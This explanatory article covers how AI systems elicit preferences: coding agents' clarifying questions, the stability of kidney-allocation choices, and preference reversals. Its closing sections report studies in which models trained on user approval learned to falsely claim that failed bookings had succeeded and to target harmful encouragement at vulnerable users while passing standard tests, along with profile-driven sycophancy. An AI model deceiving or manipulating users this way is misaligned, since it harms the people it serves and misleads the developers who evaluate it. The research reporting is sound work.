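These answers apply to one task and do not build up a user profile. Claude may also start to overlook them as the conversation grows. For larger features, Anthropic therefore suggests having Claude interview the user and write the answers into a specification, then starting a new session from that document. A good specification lists the files involved and what is out of scope, and ends with a test of the whole feature. Users can put lasting rules in a separate file that Claude reads at the start of every session.

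Cursor saves its plans as files. If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which is often faster than fixing the code with follow-up requests.

### The questions behind "add login"

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "add login" to a website where a company's staff read internal reports. Three questions matter most:

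| Question | Possible answer | What the agent builds |
|---|---|---|
| How do people sign in? | With an email address and password | Password storage and a way to reset forgotten passwords |
| | With their company account | A link to the company's existing sign-in page, with no stored passwords |
| Who can have an account? | Anyone who registers | A public sign-up form |
| | Only people an administrator invites | An invitation page and no sign-up form |
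| What requires an account? | Reading and editing | A check on every page |
| | Editing only | A check only when someone saves a change |

These answers could lead to eight different programs. An agent that didn't ask might choose passwords and a public sign-up form, which many websites use. Users could log in, so the feature would seem to work, but any stranger could register and read the company's reports.

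The agent doesn't need to ask which database the site uses, because it can find out from the code.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when guessing has a higher expected cost than interrupting the user:

ask if p × W > A

p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, W is the developer time lost to a wrong guess, and A is the developer time taken by each question. The figures in this table, including two minutes for A, are illustrative.

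| Question | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do people sign in? | 40% | 90 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Who can have an account? | 10% | 240 minutes | 24 minutes |
| What requires an account? | 25% | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| What should the button say? | 50% | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |

The agent should ask the first three questions and guess the fourth. It is least sure about the button's label, but a wrong label is easy to change. Its guess about who can have an account is probably right, but a mistake there would be hard to fix.

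Much of the time a developer loses to questions comes from the interruption itself. If a developer needs four minutes to get back to other work and one minute to answer each question, three separate interruptions take 15 minutes, while one interruption with all three questions takes seven. This favours asking several questions at once, before work starts. However, an answer can make the next question unnecessary, and some gaps appear only once the agent has started. Unlike Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex favours asking one question at a time. Rao's *Feat: request user input tool*, the change that added Codex's question tool, instructs the model to prefer a single question unless several independent decisions are holding up the work.

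Codex has since made its questions less disruptive. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes questions that wait in a queue while the user types something else. The user can answer them later or skip them.

The rule also requires an estimate of whether the answer would change anything. *CONTRA* (2026) checks this by generating programs for the alternative answers and running them. It keeps a question only if the programs behave differently, much as M R and colleagues give a question no value if no answer would change the image. With four agents, CONTRA was better than the comparison methods at asking the key questions and avoiding needless ones. The check can show that an answer matters, but it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do.

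### How much performance questions recover

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 real software issues, such as bug reports, from GitHub. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary without the details needed to solve it. The models tried to solve the issues from the full text, from the summary alone, or from the summary after questioning GPT-4o, which played the user who had reported the issue. In the last condition, the instructions told the models that the user had more information and required them to ask for it.

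Asking questions helped every model, with improvements of up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had when given the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These percentages overstate how much of the lost performance the questions recovered. If a model solves 50% of issues with full information, 30% from summaries and 40% after asking questions, it reaches 80% of its full performance but recovers only half of the loss. No model improved by more than 74%, so a model that reached 80% of its full performance recovered at most about 63% of the loss. For Claude Sonnet 4, the limit is about 77%.

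The two Sonnet models read the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, but they got about the same amount of information. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the issue didn't know, while Llama's questions were too general.

A more recent test, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used larger projects and newer models. Its 100 tasks were based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. A task counted as a success only if the program passed every test.

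| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 51.5% |

Of nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the tasks.

The large gains are partly due to how the tests work. The requests could leave out how to start the program or what form its output should take, and a program that got these wrong could fail the tests even if it was otherwise useful. A second model also checked the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness, which doesn't happen with real clients.

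Agents sometimes misunderstand the answers they get. Li, Wang and colleagues had the agents explain the requirements after questioning the client. Depending on the model, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements wrong even though the client had fully disclosed them. These misunderstandings often carried over into the code. The programs passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agents explained correctly, but for only 34% to 68% of those they explained incorrectly.

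The original Upwork conversations support asking early. Of the requirements that clients revealed after their initial request, an average of 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so a single round of questions at the start of a real job would probably miss some of them.

### Telling incomplete requests from complete ones

An agent also has to recognise when it needs to ask. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave the models either a full issue or a summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. They tried three instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees.

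The table shows each model's result with the instruction that gave it the highest accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last two columns apply the expected-cost rule to these results to give the average cost per request, assuming that half of all requests are incomplete and that asking always fixes the problem.

| Model | Correct decisions | Asked about complete issues | Failed to ask about incomplete issues | Cost if asking takes 2 minutes and a wrong guess 60 | Cost if asking takes 10 minutes and a wrong guess 20 |
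|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 3% | 18% | 6.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84% | 24% | 9% | 3.9 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 31% | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 6% | 66% | 20.2 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 93% | 6% | 3.7 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% | 100% | 30.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

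The most accurate model does not always save the most time. When wrong guesses take a long time to fix, Llama wastes less time than Claude Sonnet 4, although it asks almost every time and barely distinguishes complete issues from incomplete ones. Asking every time would take only two minutes per request. Claude Sonnet 4 does best when interruptions take up more time and mistakes take less. The figures overstate Llama's performance because its vague questions often would not fix the problem.

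Small changes in the instructions had large effects. With the most neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete issues instead of 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three wordings.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging when to ask. SWE-Clar can't show whether they are, because its instructions required the agents to ask. But the Ambig-SWE test should have been easy, since its summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the full issues. Real incomplete issues contain more code and error messages, which could make the gaps harder to notice. *ClarEval* (2026) creates several kinds of gap in small programming problems by omitting information, removing constraints or making precise wording vague.

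### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

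Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). A well-timed question might have prevented some of those interruptions.

Asking more questions on hard tasks fits the expected-cost rule, because mistakes on those tasks usually take longer to fix. But the rate alone doesn't show whether the questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping.

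The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and the current rate may be lower. New sessions now normally start in auto mode, which Anthropic says encourages Claude to work without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude still asks them when the user's request explicitly calls for it. In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude's actions, but it looks mainly for security risks and actions beyond the request, so it might not flag a public sign-up form on a site that should be invitation-only.

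### Missing options and unread defaults

Multiple-choice questions can leave out what the user wants. If the developer wants staff to sign in through a link sent by email, neither option in the login example fits. They could type this under "Other", but they might settle for the closest option instead, as some of APE's users may have done. That may be good enough for a picture, but in a login system it may mean storing passwords that the company didn't want to store.

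The "Other" option also doesn't help with a question the agent never asks, such as what should happen to an account when an employee leaves. If the application allows it, Claude Code can accept a general reply instead of answers to the listed questions, but the user still has to think of the missing requirement.

Another risk is that users will accept a recommended option without reading it. Codex puts its recommended option first and labels it, which saves time for users with no opinion. But users who click it without reading get the same program as if Codex hadn't asked. The agent's guess also now looks like the user's decision, so people have less reason to check it. Anthropic warns that by the tenth request for permission to run a command or edit a file, people are "just clicking through". The same could easily happen with a long series of questions.

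The expected-cost rule can account for users who answer questions without reading them. If u is the share of questions answered this way, asking is worthwhile only if (1 − u) × p × W > A. In the login example, asking who can have an account saves an expected 24 minutes if the developer always reads the question and 12 if they read it half the time, so it would still be worth two minutes. Asking what requires an account would stop being worthwhile if developers answered without reading the question more than 80% of the time.

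A vendor can't measure u from clicks alone, because people also choose a recommended option when it is right. Changing the order of the options for some users would help show whether people choose an option for its content or just because it comes first.

Some agents continue without an answer from the user. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a Cursor user reported that the agent sometimes asked up to ten questions at once, then carried on before they could finish answering and lost what they had written. Claude Code's questions could also time out by default until July 2026, when Anthropic made the timeout optional. Microsoft's code editor VS Code has an Autopilot setting that automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). This makes the work faster, but the agent learns nothing new about what the user wants.

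## Kidney allocation: people who answer the same question differently

Elicitation systems usually treat a user's first answer as final, since asking twice takes up the user's time. For example, when a developer tells a coding agent that only invited staff can have accounts, the agent doesn't ask again. To find out how often people repeat their answers, researchers have asked members of the public more than once which of the same two patients should receive a kidney.

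### From pairwise choices to a patient ranking

The method comes from work on kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most people a transplant, but several sets can tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break the ties:

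1. A hundred online participants named features of a patient that a policy should or should not consider. The researchers kept the three most popular: age, health behaviour and general health.
2. They gave each feature two values, such as 30 or 70 years old, which made eight patient profiles.
3. Another 289 people chose between all 28 possible pairs of profiles.
4. The Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score for each profile.
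5. The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores to choose between tied solutions.

In simulations, the highest-ranked patients (30 years old, light drinkers and otherwise healthy) received a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. The order of the profiles mattered much more than their exact scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed.

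Freedman and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Each participant also saw each pair only once, so the survey didn't test whether they would choose the same patient a day later.

### Ten sessions over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies. They asked people to take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two fictional patients. Six of the pairs came up in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

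The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. In the first study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, child dependents, past drinking and criminal record. The second study kept years of life gained and added elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and weight.

The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. They also discarded any session in which a person failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten.

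Stability was the percentage of times a person chose their more frequent choice when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who chose the same patient in eight out of ten presentations was 80% stable. On the easy pairs, average stability was at least 99% in both studies. The table shows the difficult pairs from the second study and includes only two of the five features. The last two columns give the average response time when people made their usual choice and when they chose the other patient.

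| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average stability | Usual choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 25 years, has waited 5 | Gains 20 years, has waited 7 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Gains 10 years, has waited 5 | Gains 20 years, has waited 3 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Gains 5 years, has waited 7 | Gains 10 years, has waited 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

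In the first study, only one of the three difficult pairs really divided opinion, and its stability was 89.7%.

People varied widely in how consistently they answered. Five of the 52 participants in the second study chose the same patient every time in each of the six repeated pairs, while others chose each patient half the time in a difficult pair.

The averages make people seem more consistent than they were, because stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 presentations of a pair would be about 59% stable on average. Two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same difficult pair would have conflicted about a fifth of the time.

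### Slow answers and close calls

Carelessness probably explains little of the inconsistency, because people who answered quickly were no less consistent. Average stability over all the repeated pairs in the second study was 93.1%, and it was 92.1% when the researchers counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. On the difficult pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, which suggests they were hesitating, not rushing. Slips of the mouse probably explain little too, since the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

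The number of differences between the patients didn't explain why people changed their answers. The patients in one easy pair differed in all five features, as they did in the three difficult pairs, but people gave the same answer 99% of the time, probably because four of the five features favoured the same patient.

The stability of a person's answers did depend on how close the two patients were in that person's own judgment. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a weight for each feature to each person's choices, then compared the two patients' scores. On the difficult pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The model predicts this, since it treats a choice between options of similar utility as nearly random. But the result is partly circular, because the researchers also used the answers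 to the repeated pairs to fit the weights, so a person who keeps switching between two patients will seem to value them equally.

Close calls also reveal the most about how a person weighs two considerations against each other. A system that selects informative questions will therefore tend to ask the ones a person answers least consistently, unless it makes enough allowance for noise.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and checked how often two models made the same prediction. In the second study, the models agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. For an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule, the figure was 88.6%, so more than half of the disagreement could be due to having only about 60 answers per session to learn from. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they made decisions. But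 random errors would also make the models differ, even if a person's priorities stayed the same.

Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than two models of the same person. This comparison understates how consistent people are with themselves, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person had less data.

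### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about how they made these decisions. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained their reasoning as they chose one patient from each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people had changed their answers for those pairs.

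Some people gave each patient points for favourable features, much like a weighted sum. Others chose by the most important feature and considered the next one only if the patients were close on the first. Many ignored small differences, and some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

A weighted sum represents such rules poorly, so it will make wrong predictions even about a perfectly consistent person. Repeating a question helps to distinguish these errors from those caused by inconsistency, because an inconsistent person may change their answer but someone who consistently follows an unusual rule will not.

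Four of the 20 people changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were unsure about some of their judgments, and four said they needed more information about the patients. If people make different assumptions about the missing information on different days, they may choose different patients even if their values haven't changed.

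### Answers that drift

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed a larger group of 404 people over three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The study again used 60 pairs per session and repeated six of them, twice in each session. Patients now differed in up to eight features. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, these 404 completed at least three valid sessions. They may be more conscientious than those who left, so the general public's answers could be less stable.

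When shown the same pair repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. This time, the researchers used only the non-repeated pairs to estimate how close a call each pair was for each person. Answers were still less stable on close calls, so the objection about circularity doesn't apply here. People who considered more features also gave less stable answers.

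The researchers trained a model on each session here too. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time alone explains little of the disagreement.

Keswani and colleagues then divided people by how stable their repeated answers and their session models were. They split both measures at the median, so "stable" here means more stable than about half of the participants.

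| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed how much each one mattered |

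Unstable people's answers were harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. When they instead trained one language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers together, the difference was only five points, but this model was less accurate for every group.

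Predictions for the least stable group also got slightly worse with time in three of four tests, each using a model trained on a different session. In the researchers' regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate for this group started at about 24% and rose by about 0.8 percentage points each time the number of later questions doubled. For the most stable group, it started at about 14% and rose by about 0.4 points per doubling. Over these few days, drift reduced accuracy much less than the difficulty of modelling unstable people did. Preferences have much more time to drift when someone uses a style profile for years.

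Drift can also cancel the benefit of choosing questions carefully. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people whose priorities changed after the first few questions. With few features, a method that chose questions by information gain recovered and soon did better than random questions. With many features and a drastic change, it did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because its later questions relied on outdated answers.

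### Random error or a change of mind

If the changes are random errors, the remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a person picks the patient they really prefer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will be right about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. This works only if people don't remember their first answer and repeat it.

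If people really change their minds, old answers are misleading and the system should give recent ones more weight. Suppose a person chooses patient A five times and then patient B three times. With equal weights, A leads five to three. If each answer counts 70% as much as the one after it, B gets about 70% of the total weight.

Each remedy does harm when the other explanation is right. Averaging hides a change of mind, and if someone is only making errors, the 70% rule makes even a thousand of their answers only as informative as about six equally weighted ones.

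The order of the answers can help distinguish a change of mind from random error. Five choices of A followed by three of B suggest a change of mind, whereas the same eight answers in mixed order suggest error. The time between answers also helps, because random error should make answers a week apart disagree no more often than answers an hour apart, while a lasting change of mind makes disagreement more common as the gap grows.

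Even a clear trend can be ambiguous. People in Keswani and colleagues' two groups with stable answers came to rely more on a single feature. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. But they may also have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. The researchers conclude that systems can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

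### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Both remedies assume that the person has a definite preference, at least for a while. But people may instead have constructed preferences, which they form while answering the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed how much the form of the question can matter, using pairs of bets like this one:

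| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Amount to lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

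People chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. If they had the same preference in both tasks and only made random errors, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. People also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A bet that could win $16 therefore gets a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

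Reversals also occurred when 14 people played for real money and went through all the choices and prices three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six people still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

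The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 and showed some of them how it could cost them money. Suppose someone values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter could sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for $4, making $2 each time. Six people changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this trick. Two insisted that their original answers were right.

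Repeating the questions and averaging the answers would not help here. It would make the results for choices and for prices more precise, but the two would still rank the bets in opposite orders. Giving recent answers more weight would only favour whichever task came last.

Constructed preferences can still be predictable. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* reports that people choose and price in highly regular ways, but that the two tasks seem to involve very different mental processes. A system can therefore use people's choices to predict their other choices, but its designers have less reason to assume that the same utilities will predict ratings or prices.

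*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies a similar distinction to the ratings that developers use to train language models. It examines 44 cases where someone rated the same content differently on different occasions. In 57% of them, the content gave people no basis for a stable preference, so there was probably no preference to learn. Another 32% were constructed preferences, where people could reasonably judge the content by conflicting standards. Only one case was a genuine preference that had changed. The sample is small, but it suggests that systems should often drop a question rather than repeat it.

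When a constructed preference matters, someone has to decide which way of asking should count. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people where their answers conflict. This gives people a chance to settle on a view, although the way a system presents the conflict may influence that view.

### When imperfect answers are good enough

Boerstler and colleagues point out that 80% to 90% stability is enough for many purposes. It may not matter if someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. People also answered very consistently when they clearly preferred one patient, so a single session may be enough to learn strong preferences. In the second study, models of individual participants had an average accuracy of 89%, slightly higher than the stability on difficult pairs, evidently because most pairs were easier.

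Errors on close calls also matter very little to the person choosing, who values the two options almost equally. But a passing mood could then decide who gets a transplant. Boerstler and colleagues note that the choice still matters to the patients, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

Random errors do less harm when a system pools many people's answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer patient A, and everyone mistakenly picks the patient they don't prefer 14% of the time. A still wins, with about 57% of the votes. Pooling suits Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaking, which depends almost entirely on the order of the profiles. Pooling would not correct a bias caused by the form of the question, since everyone is asked the question in the same form.

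Choosing questions carefully can still help when people's answers are moderately noisy. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, questions chosen for information gain worked better than random ones when people made errors mainly when choosing between options they valued almost equally.

### From patients to pictures

People's taste in pictures is not obviously more stable than their choices about patients. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had people rank paintings and photographs of faces and landscapes. They describe the stability of these rankings as "on the whole rather low", with the most stable tastes in early to middle adulthood. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a correlation of 0.66 between people's ratings of moral dilemmas and the same people's ratings six to eight days later. Neither result can be compared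 directly with the kidney studies, because people ranked or rated the options instead of choosing between two.

Close calls probably matter outside kidney allocation too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI-written answers and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had originally found it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had found it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. The lower consistency on close calls fits the rise in PAMELA's accuracy when its developers excluded near-ties.

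Measuring stability is harder with images. A shuffled list of patient features is easy to forget, but people may recognise an image and repeat their earlier choice from memory. Using a new image in a similar style avoids this, but then a different answer may be due to some other difference between the images.

Preference reversals may be weaker for pictures than for bets. People pricing a bet can start from the amount it can win, since both are in dollars, but people rating an image have no such number. Even so, a designer who trains a model on slider ratings and uses it to predict choices needs to test it on choices, as PAMELA did with its tuned images.

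The remedies differ more. In kidney allocation, it matters whether a person changed their mind for a good reason, because someone else bears the consequences. Someone using an image generator who gets bored with muted colours doesn't need to justify wanting vivid ones, so the generator has more reason to follow recent choices. Mistakes also matter less there, since the user sees each picture and can reject it. But if the user is tired, as Gwern was at the end of a long session, the generator should discount the most recent choices.

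## Systems that change the preferences they measure

A system that follows a user's most recent choices treats a change in those choices as a change in the user's own taste. But the system may have caused the change by how it asked its questions or what it showed. This risk is greater when people construct their preferences as they answer, because they have no earlier view to check their answers against.

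### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system to score highly with a reward model built from people's choices. The reward model has to assume what people base their choices on, and if the assumption is wrong, it may learn the wrong goal. One remedy is to use a more realistic assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead deliberately influenced people's answers, trying to make them fit the assumption.

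Participants learned a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move costs one point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. They then chose between pairs of short paths. Two sensible rules can disagree about the same pair, as in this invented example with two paths of three moves each:

| Path | Score so far | Moves left to the destination | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
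| A, which collects a coin | −2 | 6 | 42 |
| B, which heads for the destination | −3 | 2 | 45 |

Someone who compares the scores so far picks A, and someone who compares the best possible final scores picks B. Most RLHF research assumes that people compare scores so far, an assumption that makes the reward model simpler to train. Either score can serve as the utility in the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other:

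- displaying the relevant numbers beside each path, without telling people to use them
- training people to calculate the relevant score and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs
- changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, first without and then with the intervention. The display test had about 40 people in each group, and the other tests had nine or ten.

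| Intervention | Choices matching the score so far | Choices matching the best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display had a large effect, but a real system could not use it, because calculating the numbers requires knowing the goal that the system is trying to learn. Training is more practical, but the trained groups also got a question that named the rule, such as which path had the highest score so far, so some participants may simply have been following instructions. Training people to compare best possible final scores did not carry over to a new game, where participants reported more trouble concentrating.

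Changing the question worked for only one of the two rules, and it can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the only significant effect of a question designed to move people towards a third rule was to move them towards a different one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their method changes how people express their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. They used the game's true points to check the result. In most tests, reward models trained on the influenced answers led to near-perfect play more often than those trained on ordinary answers. The main exception was when people were trained to compare scores so far. The researchers attribute this at least partly to gaps in the set of paths people saw.

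But people did not always agree with the rule they were following. Participants trained to compare scores so far followed that rule about three quarters of the time, but rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for the other rule. Without any influence, people's choices fitted the best possible final score better, so moving them towards the more common assumption moved them away from their own way of judging. Once people have learned to follow a model, a close fit between their answers and the model is not evidence that it describes how they think.

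The paper also suggests that designers may want people to follow a particular rule because it allows a simpler algorithm or needs less data. This strengthens the worry about imposing the model, since what counts as a good answer could then depend on what is convenient for the algorithm.

The argument for influencing people is strongest when a task has a known goal, as the game does. Taste has no such goal to check answers against. If an image generator asked "Which image is better made?" instead of "Which image do you prefer?", users might answer more consistently but reveal less about what they like. A designer could test this by asking users, in neutral words, to choose between images made from each set of answers.

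Another option is to ask both kinds of question and keep the answers separate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket may still be a bad decision, so the two answers together provide more information than either alone.

### Learning which users to mislead

A system can also exploit what it learns about people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024, published 2025) trained language models to earn users' approval.

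The main model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations. The settings included booking travel, answering political questions and talking through personal problems.

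When all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the travel setting, for example, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give the model a bad rating if it told them, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In a more realistic test, nearly all users rewarded sound advice about their problems, and as few as 2% rewarded replies that encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those few users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified those users from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions contained no such hints.

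A calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets two. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100. Training favours this last model because it gains two approvals, a small improvement, without losing any from the other 98 users.

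Personalization relies on the same ability to treat users differently. A reward model that learns only what people like on average would have missed these two users. A more accurate model of individual users would have identified them. Whether that helped or harmed them would depend on how well their approval reflected what they needed.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect in the setting with personal problems, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the travel setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

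Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safe examples improved the scores without fixing the problem. A developer who checked only average scores could therefore conclude that the model was safe for everyone.

The study had no human users, and its simulated users may be more extreme than real ones. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users would have to give such ratings. They also cite another 2024 study, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all these models are now old, and the experiment does not show how often current assistants behave this way.

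Later research has tested manipulation on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Simulated users can help measure the first but provide little evidence about the second.

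No reliable remedy exists yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most proposals for training models to avoid manipulation have had mixed success or require cumbersome tests. Rewarding a model for true statements can unintentionally teach it subtler forms of deception. Labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are no harder to deceive.

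### Profiles that make models more agreeable

A stored profile can affect a model's answers without further training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied whether giving a model more information about a user leads to sycophancy, meaning agreement meant to please the user.

In the study, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. A language model then condensed each student's conversations into a profile.

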